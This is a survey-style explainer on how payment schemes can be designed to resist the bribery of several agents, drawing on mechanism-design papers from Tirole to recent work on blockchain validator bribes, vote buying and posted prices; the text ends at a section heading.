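# Designing payments that resist the bribery of several agents

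## What does it mean for a payment scheme to resist bribery?

Organisations pay auditors to check a company's books, inspectors to visit building sites and panels to rate products. Someone with a stake in the findings can bribe them to lie or keep quiet. Mechanism design, a branch of economic theory, studies how to design rules and payments for people who know things the rule-maker does not. Its early models mostly assumed that these people act separately. In 1986 the economist Jean Tirole brought private deals between them into the theory. Laffont and Martimort (1997), in *Collusion under Asymmetric Information*, then worked out which contracts still work when the people under contract can collude while each holds some private information.

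Papers in this field use different names for the same roles. The *designer* (often "the principal") sets the official payments and relies on the reports. An *agent* is anyone the designer pays for a report or an action. An *inspector* (also "monitor" or "supervisor") is an agent who examines a *suspect*, the party that gains if a damaging report is suppressed. The *briber*, who may be the suspect, another agent or an outsider, offers agents money to deviate.

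### A reward larger than the bribe

*Turning Bribes into Lemons* (Stapenhurst and Clausen, 2026) opens with a developer who will make £10 million from a hotel if a regulator approves it. The regulator worries about local wildlife and hires an auditor. If the hotel is harmful, the auditor will probably find *hard evidence*, meaning evidence she can destroy but cannot invent. The paper then gives the obvious remedy for bribery, which is to promise the auditor £10.1 million for producing evidence. To match that, the developer would have to pay her more than his whole profit.

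The remedy works no matter who makes the first offer or how well the two know each other, because no bribe would leave both of them better off. But it is very expensive. The regulator pays £10.1 million every time the auditor finds something, which is more than the hotel was worth to the developer. Fines for the auditor could replace part of this payment, but *limited liability*, a cap on what an agent can lose, usually rules out fines that large. Much of the theory is about finding a smaller payment that still prevents bribery.

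A similar calculation applies to an ordinary salary. *Making Corruption Harder* (Ortner and Chassang, 2017) studies an inspector who earns a wage *w* and loses it if the designer catches a false report, which happens with probability *q*. Lying therefore costs the inspector *qw* on average, so he will lie for any bribe above that. Where nobody offers bribes, the designer can deter the offence at a wage of zero, since the inspector has no reason to lie. Once bribes are possible, a fixed wage deters the offence only if it is at least the suspect's gain from the offence divided by *q*. If the gain is 10 and the designer catches one false report in four, the wage must be at least 40. At a wage of 40, a suspect who had already offended would still pay the bribe, because in the model he would lose more from prosecution than he gained from the offence. But the bribe would equal his whole gain, so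 he has no reason to offend in the first place. Deterring the offence and deterring the bribe are therefore separate goals, and a scheme can achieve one without the other.

If a second auditor has a copy of the same evidence, the developer has to bribe both. The regulator can then promise each auditor £5.05 million, and the price of silence is still £10.1 million. This doesn't save the regulator any money yet, because it pays both auditors when both report. If a bank would also lose £4 million should the hotel fall through, the bank and the developer can raise £14 million between them, which is enough to bribe both auditors. For the scheme to resist bribery, the rewards of all the agents whose silence the briber needs, minus their costs of reporting, must therefore add up to more than the combined gain of everyone who might contribute to the bribe.

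### What the official contract promises

A *mechanism* specifies what agents may report, which decision follows from each set of reports, and what the designer pays to whom. An agent's *type* is its private information. With two auditors, each one's type is whether she has found evidence, and the regulator refuses permission if either produces any. Suppose producing evidence costs an auditor £1 million in lost business from other developers. The regulator pays her £3 million if both auditors produce evidence, and nothing otherwise.

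Write uᵢ(rᵢ, r₋ᵢ) for the payoff of agent i, whose true type is θᵢ, when it reports rᵢ and the others report r₋ᵢ. The mechanism is *Bayesian incentive compatible* if, for every agent, every type and every alternative report rᵢ,

E[uᵢ(θᵢ, θ₋ᵢ) | θᵢ] ≥ E[uᵢ(rᵢ, θ₋ᵢ) | θᵢ].

If the others tell the truth, an agent does best on average by telling the truth too, given what she believes about them. For example, an auditor who has evidence and sees an even chance that her colleague has it too expects 3 × ½ − 1 = 0.5 from producing it and 0 from hiding it, so she produces it.

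Truth-telling is a *dominant strategy* if uᵢ(θᵢ, r₋ᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(rᵢ, r₋ᵢ) whatever the others report. It is not dominant under the matching rule, because an auditor whose colleague stays silent loses 1 by speaking up. A flat payment of 3 for evidence makes it dominant, because she nets 2 whatever her colleague does.

The *participation constraint* requires that an agent do at least as well by accepting the contract as by refusing it. *Robustly Collusion-Proof Implementation* (Che and Kim, 2006) imposes it for each type separately, so it must hold even for an auditor who already knows she has found nothing. She earns no reward under either rule, so if she could make 0.5 elsewhere, the regulator must add a fee of 0.5.

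Designers could also use ballots, auctions or long rounds of interviews. The *revelation principle* lets theorists consider only mechanisms in which agents report their types truthfully, because some such mechanism can reproduce any outcome that agents reach in equilibrium under other rules. Myerson (2007), in *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, proves this with an imaginary mediator. The mediator collects everyone's true type in confidence, works out the lies each would have told under the original rules, and carries out whatever those lies would have led to. If an auditor would have inflated her damage estimate by a tenth, she gives the mediator the true figure and the mediator adds the tenth. She cannot gain by lying to the mediator, because if she could, the strategy the mediator uses for her would not have been her best one under the original rules.

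Allan Gibbard formulated the first version of the revelation principle in 1973, and several researchers independently extended it to Bayesian equilibrium, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2007). The academy also notes that the principle does not deal with mechanisms that have several equilibria. This gap matters for bribery because the matching rule has a bad equilibrium in which both auditors hide their evidence, since hiding is each auditor's best response when the other hides.

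### Deviating together

Each of these conditions compares an honest report with a lie that one agent tells alone. A Nash equilibrium requires only that no agent gain by deviating while the others don't. Under the flat rule, honesty is a dominant strategy, and each auditor with evidence nets 2 by producing it. If the developer offers each of them 2.5 to hide it, they accept, he keeps 5 of his 10, and the regulator approves a harmful hotel. Dominance ensures that honesty is best whatever the other agents report, but it doesn't protect against bribes.

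The matching rule is even weaker. Once one auditor has taken a bribe to stay silent and the other knows it, the other has no reason to speak, so the developer needs to bribe only one of them. The bribe must be just over 2 if she knows that her colleague also has evidence, and just over 0.5 if she knows only that the chance of this is even.

When the parties know one another's types, a payment scheme resists bribery by a coalition if the members' total payoff, including the briber's, is at least as high from honest reports as from any other set of reports. Under the flat rule, the total is 4 for honesty and 10 for silence, so the parties can share a gain of 6 by staying silent. Two flat rewards of 6.05 would raise the honest total to 10.1. The revelation principle omits this test. Laffont and Martimort point out that applying the principle to a group assumes that the members cannot enforce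 agreements among themselves, or that the designer can prevent such agreements at no cost.

Under the strongest standard in *Collusion-proof Auction Design using Side Information* (2025), a scheme must withstand colluding bidders who act as one party and freely exchange goods and money. Designing for this is so hard that much earlier work uses weaker standards. Some of it limits the size of the coalition, and some requires group strategyproofness, meaning that no coalition can make one member better off without making another worse off. Group strategyproofness leaves out compensation in money, which is a serious omission here. The flat payment of 3 satisfies it, but £5 million in bribes still defeats the rule.

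A payment scheme is *bribe-proof* if no agent can profitably pay another to misreport. *Collusion-proof* is broader: no feasible side contract of the kind the model allows makes its parties better off. *Bribeproof mechanisms for two-values domains* (2015) gives an example of a scheme that is bribe-proof but not collusion-proof. In the example, a buyer chooses between two routes, each with two owners whose costs can be 2 or 4. When every owner's cost is 2, the buyer pays each owner on the chosen route 3, fixed fees aside, so each nets 1. If one of them pretends that her cost is 4, the job moves to the other route, so she loses 1 and the two owners there gain 1 each. Neither of those two can profitably bribe her alone, but they can together, because their combined gain of 2 exceeds her loss.

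Bribery is harder to resist when the coalition can include everyone. *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful* (2014), on online reputation systems, treats full resistance as trivially impossible in that case. If all the reporters may collude and subsidise one another, official payments have no leverage over them, because the coalition can send whichever reports pay best and the designer has nothing else to compare them with. The hotel regulator avoids this problem because the auditors' evidence is hard, so they can lie only by withholding it.

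### What the models assume about the bribe

A *side contract* is an agreement, hidden from the designer, that fixes what its parties report and what they pay one another. Che and Kim write it as two functions of the agents' types, one giving their reports, which may be random, and the other giving side payments that sum to zero. Results in this field can reverse when the details of that contract change, so it is important to know which details a paper assumes.

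In many models, a third party with no private information, called an *organiser*, designs, proposes and enforces the side deal. Few real conspiracies have an organiser, so this assumption deliberately favours the colluders. Stapenhurst and Clausen, who call their organiser the mafia, explain that the assumption is useful because, by the revelation principle, an organiser can reproduce the outcome of any haggling, auction or arbitration the parties might have used instead. A scheme that defeats the organiser therefore defeats all of those too. In other models, a party to the deal makes the offer. *Modeling collusion as an informed principal problem* does this for a side contract between two agents, and *Bribing and Signalling in Second Price Auctions* lets one fixed bidder offer a bribe. An informed briber's offer can reveal private information. For example, a developer who opens at £9 million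 tells the auditor a good deal about what her silence is worth.

A bribe might be a flat sum, be payable only if the hotel wins approval, or vary with what the agents have told the organiser. It can also buy something other than a false report. *Contracts to Prevent Corruption in Auctions* (Knyazev and Pivard, 2026) models a bidder who pays the auctioneer to see the rival bids. In this model, the seller can often prevent the bribe by tying the auctioneer's pay to revenue.

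A bribe is hard to enforce if the auditor can take the money and report anyway. Ortner and Chassang remove this difficulty by having the inspector destroy the evidence in front of the suspect, and most of this literature likewise assumes that the parties keep their word. This assumption makes bribery easier, so a positive result for the designer is more convincing. The assumption has limits, though, since the mafia in Stapenhurst and Clausen's model cannot use violence or punish anyone for refusing a bribe.

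What the parties know about one another matters as much. Two people with no secrets from each other should find any deal that benefits both, and then the designer must again pay the full benchmark. If each keeps some information private, they may fail to agree on a deal that would benefit both.

Models also differ in when agents can collude. In Che and Kim's model, the agents learn their types, the designer proposes a mechanism, and each agent accepts or refuses it. Only then does the organiser propose a side contract. If anyone refuses the side contract, they all play the official mechanism separately, so a bribe has to beat what each agent would expect to get that way. Agents who collude before accepting have more options, since they can share information and coordinate on whether to accept at all. *Modeling collusion as an informed principal problem* compares the two timings and finds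 that when collusion comes after acceptance, a dominant-strategy version of the best no-collusion contract is collusion-proof.

Finally, the evidence may be *soft*, meaning a bare statement that can be true or false. The £10.1 million reward then pays the same for an invented finding as for a real one, so the benchmark encourages false accusations. Stapenhurst and Clausen cite a 2021 result by Bruno Strulovici that, if all evidence is soft, corruptible inspectors report honestly only under unbounded rewards and punishments, at least among schemes without random incentives. Ortner and Chassang assume an intermediate case, in which the inspector can send either report but risks detection for a false one.

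### Myerson's method and the wider Bayesian literature

A bribe is a purchase, so the well-developed theory of trade under private information applies to it. In an example from Myerson's Nobel lecture, an object, which here could be an auditor's silence, is worth 0 or 80 to its seller and 100 or 20 to a buyer. Each knows only their own value and thinks the other's two values equally likely. If a mediator always sets the price halfway between the values they report, a seller with value 0 expects to gain 30 by being honest and 45 by claiming 80, and so has a reason to lie. The symmetric plan that achieves the most trade while keeping both sides honest still misses a mutually beneficial deal one time in twelve. Missed deals are a loss in ordinary trade, but a designer trying to prevent bribery wants them. Some schemes create private information on purpose, for instance by keeping an inspector's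 reward secret from the suspect.

*Myerson's method* is named after Roger Myerson's 1981 paper on optimal auctions. Applied to bribery, it treats the briber as a designer who must buy silence from agents without knowing their prices. The analyst fixes an arbitrary side contract and uses the agents' incentive constraints to work out how much each type must receive to reveal itself. Participation constraints set a minimum, since no agent will accept less than the official mechanism already offers. Together, these constraints give the least the briber must spend to get the pattern of silence in that contract. If this exceeds his gain for every pattern, no bribe works. Stapenhurst and Clausen prove their main blocking result this way. Because the briber cannot tell types apart, an agent earns extra money, called its *information rent*, which raises the effective price of silence from the agent's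 true cost to a higher "virtual cost".

The method is Bayesian, since the briber holds beliefs about types and works with averages. The wider Bayesian literature also exploits correlation between what the agents know. Two auditors who inspect the same site will tend to find the same things, so the regulator can check each report against the other, as the matching rule did crudely. An organiser who hears both auditors in private can run the same check and so avoid paying them rents. Stapenhurst and Clausen have the designer give the parties private information to obstruct bribes, and they keep each party's information independent of the other's to prevent this check.

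## How cheaply can an outsider buy many agents whose payoffs it knows?

Suppose a briber needs *m* agents to deviate, and each would lose *s* by doing so. If he offers each slightly more than *s*, he spends about *m* times *s*. The hotel regulator relied on this calculation when it promised two auditors £5.05 million each. The calculation suggests that bribery becomes more expensive as the number of agents grows.

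Suppose 11 reporters vote on whether a claim is true, and each earns 10 for matching the majority. If the claim is true, a briber can get all 11 to lie for nothing by making each payment depend on the other votes. If he instead paid for each lie whatever the others did, he would need to buy six lies for just over 60 in total, because a reporter who lies while the rest are honest loses 10.

### A promise that costs nothing to keep

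Andrew Miller devised the best-known scheme of this kind, and Buterin (2015) worked out its consequences in *The P + epsilon Attack*. The scheme targets SchellingCoin, a proposed system for recording facts about the outside world on a *blockchain*, a shared ledger that many computers maintain without a central owner. SchellingCoin's users vote on a fact and earn a reward P if they match the majority. A user who expects the others to vote honestly therefore does best by voting honestly too.

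The briber promises P + ε, where ε is any small sum, to everyone who votes his way, but he pays only if his side loses the vote. With P = 10 and ε = 0.1, one of the 11 reporters faces these payoffs:

| What the other ten do | She tells the truth | She lies, without the promise | She lies, with the promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most tell the truth | 10 | 0 | 10.1 |
| Most lie | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Five do each | 10 | 10 | 10 |

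Buterin's table has only the first two rows, and in both the promise makes lying better. In the third row, the reporter's own vote settles the majority, so she earns 10 either way. Lying is therefore never worse than honesty and usually better. If all 11 reporters reason like this, the lie wins unanimously and the briber owes nothing. The attack works even on reporters who are certain it will fail, because they expect to collect the bribe.

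The promise in effect insures liars against their only risk, which is ending up in the minority. The briber prevents that outcome by offering the insurance to everyone.

*Analysing Attacks on Blockchain Systems in a Layer-based Approach* (2024) gets the condition for payment backwards. Its explanation has the briber paying only if he wins, but its payoff table has him paying when he loses. If he paid only on winning, a reporter who expected his colleagues to be honest would earn 10 from telling the truth and 0 from lying, so honesty would remain an equilibrium. A successful briber would also owe 11 bribes.

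Bitcoin has the same weakness, according to Buterin. Its *miners* compete to add blocks of transactions to the ledger. At the time, they earned 25 bitcoins for a block on the version of the ledger that became generally accepted, and nothing for a block on a losing version. A briber could promise 25.01 bitcoins to any miner who worked on his version if that version lost.

Larger stakes are one possible defence. Buterin credits Paul Sztorc with a rule under which voters put down deposits and the minority loses its whole deposit when a vote is close. If each of the 11 reporters deposits 200, a liar who narrowly loses is 210 worse off, so the briber must promise more than that. Up to five liars could claim the money, so he must convince the reporters that he could pay about 1,050 instead of 50. The attack still costs him nothing if he convinces them, so deposits only keep out bribers too poor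 to make the promise credible.

Another defence lets the next round of voting decide who earned the reward in this one, which is meant to force the briber to corrupt every later round as well. Buterin found that the briber can instead pay outright to corrupt a single distant round. Reporters in the round before it will expect that result and vote accordingly, and so on back to the present.

The reporters could also try to exploit the briber. If six tell the truth and five lie, the truth wins, the liars collect 10.1 each, and the group earns 110.5 instead of 110. But none of the six has a good reason to stay honest, because each would earn just as much by lying, and more if any one other reporter switched sides.

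### The chance of being decisive

The 11 reporters care only about their pay, whereas committee members often care about what the committee decides. Dal Bó proved in *Bribing Voters* (2007) that an outsider can capture such a committee at no cost if he can reward decisive votes differently from other votes.

Dal Bó's 2004 version illustrates this with a developer who wants to buy a green from three neighbours. They decide by majority, and each would lose *L* if the sale went through. The developer offers each neighbour a penny for a yes vote, plus *L* if that vote is decisive. If a neighbour expects the other two to vote the same way, his own vote won't change the outcome, so he gains a penny by voting yes. If he expects them to split, his yes vote will cause the sale, but the developer will cover his loss and he will still gain the penny. All three therefore vote yes, so no single vote is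 decisive and she pays three pennies at most.

If one neighbour had made the decision alone, the developer would have had to pay him *L*, so giving the decision to a committee made it cheaper to corrupt. The result holds for a committee of any size and for any voting rule short of unanimity. Under unanimity every yes vote is decisive, so she must compensate everyone. Capturing the committee for free also lets her push through very wasteful sales, in which she gains far less than the neighbours lose.

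The price rises again if the developer can pay only for individual votes or only for the result. She must then fully compensate a bare majority, which costs *L* times (*N* + 1)/2 in a committee with an odd number *N* of members. Secret ballots help raise the price by hiding which votes were decisive.

Public votes also have an advantage if voters answer to someone. Suppose each of three legislators also loses *c* by voting yes, whatever the outcome, because constituents punish a bad vote. Dal Bó shows that capturing them costs 3*c* or 2(*L* + *c*), whichever is less. The briber can avoid paying *L* by making promises about decisive votes, but must still pay *c*. Agents are therefore harder to bribe if each one's reward depends on its own action, regardless of what the others do. SchellingCoin can't easily offer such a reward, because it can judge a vote only by comparing it with the other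 votes. The hotel regulator can, because hard evidence doesn't need corroboration from other agents.

Voters could also protect themselves by agreeing to fine anyone who votes yes. They would need money and a way to enforce the fines, and Dal Bó suggests this is one reason for legislators to form disciplined parties. An informal agreement on how to vote protects them less. *Collusion-Proof Vote Buying* assumes that committee members settle on the voting pattern they like best, and still finds that a briber can gain by paying more members than he needs. Each extra bribe makes every other member less likely to be decisive, so they all accept smaller bribes.

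A briber who can't tell which votes are decisive can still base each bribe on the probability that a vote is decisive. In Eric Budish's earlier work on attacks against Bitcoin, the briber compensates each miner for everything it would lose if the attack succeeded. *Decentralization Cheapens Corruptive Majority Attacks* (Newman, 2023) multiplies that loss by the chance that the miner's participation decides the result. A miner that would lose *U*, and thinks joining raises the attack's chance of success by one in a thousand, needs only *U*/1000, plus what it could have earned from honest mining in the meantime.

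Spreading power more widely makes bribery cheaper. Suppose a miner's chance of being decisive is proportional to its size, and every miner splits into two equal halves. Each half has half as much to lose and half the chance of being decisive, so it needs a quarter of the original payment for the risk. With twice as many miners, the total payment for risk falls by half. *DAO Decentralization* (2023) likewise finds that decentralisation lowers the cost of bribery in organisations whose members vote with digital tokens.

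Newman estimates the cost of rewriting about a day of Bitcoin's history, assuming that miners with 60% of the computing power are each small enough to accept. Compensating every miner in full for its lost future income would cost 158,000 block rewards. The expected cost of Newman's scheme is at most 1,942 block rewards, or about $310 million at 2023 prices. But the briber could end up owing up to about $60 billion, more than full compensation would cost. The attack is cheap only if it goes roughly as the miners expect, and they must believe that the briber could pay the $60 billion.

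### Paying for obedience or for success

A briber can pay agents for following his instructions, or pay them only if the attack succeeds. Karakostas, Kiayias and Zacharias (2024), in *Blockchain Bribing Attacks and the Efficacy of Counterincentives*, call the first a "guided" bribe and the second an "effective" bribe. They study *proof-of-stake* blockchains, where the people who maintain the ledger, called *validators*, have influence in proportion to the tokens they hold. An attack succeeds if validators holding at least a third of these tokens sign two conflicting versions of the ledger. The token loses value after a successful attack.

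All validators being honest is not an equilibrium when the briber pays for obedience. A small validator can't cause the attack alone, so it can take the money without harming the value of its own tokens. Everyone taking the bribe is an equilibrium as long as nobody holds more than two-thirds of the total. If the briber's budget is limited, there are also equilibria in which some validators take bribes but too few for the attack to succeed.

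If a briber pays only when the attack succeeds, honesty remains an equilibrium as long as no single validator holds a third of the stake, because a validator who breaks the rules alone earns no bribe. It is also an equilibrium for every validator to take the bribe, so the briber must first convince validators that enough others will join.

The 11 reporters show how these two conditions differ from the P + epsilon promise. Suppose the briber offers 10.1 to each of them:

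| When he pays a liar | Is universal honesty an equilibrium? | His bill if all 11 lie | His bill if only five lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | No | 111.1 | 50.5 |
| Only if the lie wins | Yes | 111.1 | 0 |
| Only if the lie loses | No | 0 | 50.5 |

Deposits help against bribes for obedience. Karakostas and colleagues consider a rule that confiscates the deposit of any validator who provably signs two versions. When no single validator holds a third of the stake, honesty is an equilibrium if no bribe exceeds the value of the deposit it puts at risk. But validators make their deposits in the blockchain's own token, which can lose value if an attack succeeds. Suppose a deposit is worth 100 now and would be worth 20 after a successful attack, and the bribe is 50. A validator that expects the others to be honest would give up 100 to gain 50, so it refuses. If it expects the others to take the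 bribe, it would give up only 20, so it accepts. The more an attack would reduce the token's value, the easier the attack is to sustain once validators expect it.

In January 2024, validators on Ethereum, the largest proof-of-stake blockchain, had deposits worth $64.6 billion. Karakostas and colleagues calculate that if a briber has less than a third of this, $21.5 billion, there is an equilibrium in which the attack fails, though there may be others in which it succeeds.

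### Would the briber really pay?

The P + epsilon attack works only if the reporters believe that the briber will pay after losing, when he has nothing left to gain from them. Buterin suggested that the briber could stake his reputation, have a trusted third party hold the money, or write the promise into a program that runs on a blockchain.

In *Bribers, Bribers on The Chain, Is Resisting All in Vain?* (2025), Soóki-Tóth, Seres and colleagues wrote three programs for bribing Ethereum validators. The briber deposits money in the program, which automatically pays any validator that proves it did what the briber asked, for instance by submitting a digital signature, so the validator doesn't have to trust the briber. Each step costs at most a few dollars in fees.

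One of the programs buys votes for a rival version of the most recent part of the ledger. A briber whose turn it is to add the next two blocks can use it to erase the block before them. Soóki-Tóth and colleagues calculate that the bribes total less than 0.09 ether, about $334. By their formula, a briber with a tenth of all deposits would need about half of the remaining validators to accept. The attack is cheap because a validator who accepts gives up only the small reward for one correct vote. The billions of dollars in deposits don't protect against it, because Ethereum's rules don't confiscate deposits for this kind of vote.

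Another program pays validators to quit, at a cost of 9.23 ether each, to increase the briber's share of those who remain. To raise its share from 23.9% to 33%, the largest group of validators would have to buy out about 318,000 others for roughly 2.9 million ether, or more than $10 billion. The group's extra income wouldn't cover that, so it would need some other motive. Validators could also quit, collect the bribe and rejoin under a new name. Automatic enforcement makes the briber's promise to pay believable, but the total cost still depends on what each agent gives up and how many agents the briber needs.

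These figures come from working programs and calculated incentives. Soóki-Tóth and colleagues had to assume how many validators would take a bribe. A program can also pay only for conduct it can check, such as a signature on its own blockchain. It can't verify that an auditor has shredded a report.

Secrecy may not help where such checks are possible. In an ordinary secret ballot, someone can take a bribe and then vote as they like, so buying votes makes little sense. *DAO Decentralization* argues that token votes lack this protection because bribers can use untraceable mechanisms that guarantee both the vote and the payment. Soóki-Tóth and colleagues suggest raising the rewards for honest work, making validators wait longer to withdraw their deposits, and paying people to expose bribery, which a later section discusses.

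### Rival paymasters

People who would lose from a false report can offer bribes of their own. *Schelling Coin Bribery Bidding Wars*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, considers what happens when both sides make P + epsilon promises. The winner pays nothing, however high its bid, while the loser may have to pay its bid to almost half of the voters.

Voters now want to be on the losing side, because that side receives the bribes, so they can't all vote the same way in equilibrium. Suppose there are many voters, the official reward is 10 and the two promises are 30 and 20. Voters are indifferent between the sides only if the higher bidder wins two-thirds of the time, so even that bidder has a one-in-three chance of losing and paying 30 to nearly half of the voters. This risk makes the attack much less attractive than it first appears. A reply to the post cites a real example, the takeover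 fight in *Unocal v. Mesa Petroleum*, in which one side answered an offer of this type with another.

People will pay for a counter-bribe only if they have enough at stake. Buterin's briber avoids counter-bribes by cheating many people at once, so that each victim would rather leave it to the others to pay for resisting.

*Games Played Through Agents* (Prat and Rustichini, 2003) gives a general model of several paymasters who offer several agents money for particular actions, as the designer and the briber do. In an example from the 2001 version, one paymaster gains only if both agents do as he wants, while the other gains if either refuses. Similarly, the hotel developer needs both auditors to stay silent, while the regulator needs only one to speak.

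The auditors' silence is worth £10 million to the developer. Suppose blocking a harmful hotel is worth £6 million to the regulator. To be sure of both auditors, the developer must offer each of them £6 million, because otherwise the regulator could outbid him for one. The total of £12 million is more than he would gain, so a second auditor helps the regulator even though the developer has more at stake. If blocking the hotel were worth only £4 million to the regulator, the developer would need £8 million and could afford it.

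The regulator's advantage is partial. When its stake is more than half the developer's but less than the whole, no fixed pair of offers is stable, so the two sides must randomise. In one equilibrium, the paymaster who needs only one agent chooses at random which one to approach. Prat and Rustichini also show that the instability remains if the offer to one agent can depend on what the other does.

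In Prat and Rustichini's main model, the paymasters make their offers at the same time, but a designer usually announces its payments first. The paper mentions earlier work by Groseclose and Snyder, who found that a paymaster who moves first may want to pay more voters than it needs. Suppose a designer wants a panel of 11 to reject a project worth 60 to the briber, and both pay for individual votes. If the designer rewards only six members, the briber can buy the other five for almost nothing and needs just one more, so the designer must pay each of the six at least 60, or 360 in total. If it rewards all 11, the briber has to buy six of them, so just over 10 each is enough, or about 110 in total.

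Ensthaler, Huck and Leutgeb (2020), in *Games played through agents in the laboratory*, tested the theory with human paymasters and computerised agents. Han and Leal (2024), in *Competing Mechanisms in Games Played Through Agents*, report that the outcome with the highest total payoff was common both in that experiment and in their own. This outcome may still be bad for a designer, because the total includes the briber's gain.

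Han and Leal also ran sessions with human agents, who told each paymaster whether the other had changed its offer. The agents could sometimes earn more by lying together. Both agents told the truth in 67.3% of pairs of reports, but the estimated chance of a joint lie rose from about 9% at the start to just under 20% by the end.

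## Can a rule resist bribes whatever the agents privately know?

The bribers in the last section knew what each agent stood to lose. The designer usually knows less, and may not even know how likely each type is. The strictest standard therefore requires a rule to make every bribe unprofitable for every combination of types, even if the agents know one another's types perfectly.

The *second-price auction* does not resist bribes, even though honest bidding is a dominant strategy. The highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. *Bribeproof mechanisms for two-values domains*, by Mihalák, Penna and Widmayer, gives an example in which an item is worth 10 to one bidder and 9 to another. If both bid honestly, the first pays 9 and gains 1, while the second gains nothing. If the second bids 1 instead, the first pays 1 and gains 9. The first can therefore pay the second any amount between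 0 and 8 to bid 1, and both will be better off at the seller's expense.

### Groups that lie together

Green and Laffont (1979), in *On Coalition Incentive Compatibility*, studied a similar weakness in *Groves mechanisms* for public projects. Under these rules, people state what a project is worth to them, and the project goes ahead if the total is at least zero. The payments make honesty a dominant strategy. In the best-known version, a person pays only if her report changes the decision, and she pays what the change costs everyone else.

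Suppose a project is worth −3 to one resident and 1 to each of two others. The honest total is −1, so the project fails. If both supporters claim 3, it goes ahead, and neither pays because the other's claim would have been enough. They gain 1 each without any bribe, and the opponent loses 3. The lie is risky if they don't know the opponent's value. If that value is −5, the project goes ahead, but each supporter pays 2 because her claim is decisive.

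Green and Laffont proved that no rule can always make the efficient decision, make honesty a dominant strategy and resist coalitions. This is true even if the rule only has to resist groups of one particular size, such as five. A designer who knew which agents were colluding could treat each group as a single agent, but designers rarely know this.

Green and Laffont's result for large populations is more encouraging. If values follow a normal distribution, small groups become very unlikely, as the population grows, to find a lie that gains each member more than a fixed amount. A group is small if its size is below the sixth root of the population, which is only 10 in a population of a million. They argue that larger groups would be hard to hold together and easy to infiltrate.

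### One bribe and one lie

Schummer (2000), in *Manipulation through Bribes*, asked for much less protection. He considered only deals in which one agent pays one other agent to lie, while everyone else, including the briber, reports honestly. A rule is bribe-proof in his sense if, for all true types θ, all agents i and j and every false report rᵢ,

uᵢ(θᵢ, θ₋ᵢ) + uⱼ(θᵢ, θ₋ᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(rᵢ, θ₋ᵢ) + uⱼ(rᵢ, θ₋ᵢ).

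The definition also rules out profitable lies by an agent acting alone. Schummer's results hold even if the bribed agent receives only part of what the briber pays.

Even this modest requirement turns out to be very restrictive. Schummer first proved that, under a bribe-proof rule, each agent's payoff is a continuous function of any other agent's report, so a tiny change in one report can't make another agent's payoff jump. (This requires the set of possible outcomes to be closed and bounded.)

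His next theorem shows that each agent's payoff does not depend on the others' reports if there are finitely many outcomes and the possible types are *connected*, meaning that any type can change gradually into any other without leaving the set. All costs between 2 and 4 form a connected set, but the two costs 2 and 4 alone do not. The result also holds for infinitely many outcomes if the path between types is smooth enough.

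If the types are also varied enough, the rule must ignore the reports. Schummer requires that, for any type and any outcome, some other type values that outcome more, relative to every alternative, than the first type does. *On the constancy of bribe-proof solutions* (Mizukami, 2003) reaches the same conclusion under weaker conditions.

The reason is that nearly indifferent agents are cheap to bribe. Goldberg and Hartline (2004) give a short proof in *Collusion-Resistant Mechanisms for Single-Parameter Agents* for settings where each agent either gets something or doesn't. If a bidder bids slightly above her true value, she loses at most the size of the lie times the increase in her chance of winning. Under a bribe-proof rule, her rival can't gain more than that from her lie.

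We can raise her bid from 0 to 10 in *k* equal steps, taking her true value at each step to be where the step starts. The rival's gain at each step is at most 10/*k* times the increase in her chance of winning. Those increases add up to at most 1, so the rival's total gain is at most 10/*k*. This limit is 1 with ten steps and 0.01 with a thousand. Since we can make *k* as large as we like, the rival can't gain at all. The same argument in reverse shows that he can't lose either, so his payoff doesn't depend on her bid.

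The hotel regulator faces this problem if it doesn't know what reporting costs the auditor. Suppose producing evidence costs her between £0 and £12 million, and the developer knows the figure. With a reward of £10.1 million, an auditor whose cost is £10 million nets only £0.1 million by reporting, so the developer can bribe her with just over that amount. Raising the reward to £11 million leaves the same problem with auditors whose costs are near £11 million. The regulator must pay more than £22 million, so that even an auditor with the highest cost would lose more by staying silent than the developer's £10 million profit. Every auditor with evidence then reports it, and the developer's payoff no longer depends on her cost.

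This leaves few useful rules, because designers usually collect reports to make decisions that affect several people. Schummer's main exception involves two neighbours with air conditioners, one of which is noisy and lowers the other neighbour's payoff by 1 when used. A bribe-proof rule lets each neighbour control their own machine and makes the owner of the noisy one pay the other neighbour 1 to use it. Neither neighbour's choice then changes the other's payoff.

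### Prices that nobody can influence

In the settings Goldberg and Hartline study, only *posted prices* resist bribery between pairs of agents. The designer offers each agent a take-it-or-leave-it price that doesn't depend on anyone's report. Posted prices also resist coalitions of every size, since no member's report affects another's payoff. Any rule that resists bribery between pairs in these settings therefore resists it in larger groups too.

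The drawback is that the designer must set prices without learning from the bids. Suppose a seller has unlimited copies of a product, and each buyer values a copy at between 1 and 1,000. Goldberg and Hartline show that no posted-price rule can then guarantee more than about a seventh of the revenue that the best single price would raise.

They got around this by allowing a small chance that collusion pays. The seller bases prices on a rough, randomised summary of all the bids, which a small coalition can rarely change. This works only if a few bids have little effect on the summary, so it suits large markets better than it suits a panel of two auditors. *Collusion-proof Auction Design using Side Information* keeps the strict standard and gives the designer information from outside the auction.

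Posted prices are also the answer in Hagen (2023), *Collusion-proof mechanisms for multi-unit procurement*, where a buyer needs identical units from several suppliers. If suppliers can exchange money and goods, the buyer must offer all of them the same fixed price per unit and let them choose how much to sell. Unequal prices would invite another kind of side deal, in which a supplier who receives 7 per unit promises extra units and pays another supplier whose official price is 5 to make them for 6 each.

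If suppliers can't compensate one another, the buyer has more freedom, because the rule only has to be group strategyproof. Hagen's rules of this kind set one price for each possible number of active suppliers, and the price never rises as suppliers drop out.

Suppose the price is 10 if two suppliers stay in and 6 if only one does. Ann can make one unit for 3, Bob's first unit would cost him 11, and further units are too expensive for either. If Bob is honest, he drops out, and Ann sells at 6 and gains 3. If he stays in, Ann sells at 10 and gains 7, but Bob loses 1. The rule is group strategyproof because Bob is worse off, but if Ann pays him any amount between 1 and 4 to stay in, both end up better off than if he had dropped out.

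The extra freedom has limited value. Hagen finds that if the suppliers' costs are independent and drawn from the same distribution, the buyer does best by setting all these prices equal. Group-strategyproof rules also can't ensure that the cheapest suppliers make a given quantity, and if suppliers can refuse to take part, the buyer may get nothing. A later section considers what a buyer who has reliable beliefs about costs can do.

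### When each cost has only two possible values

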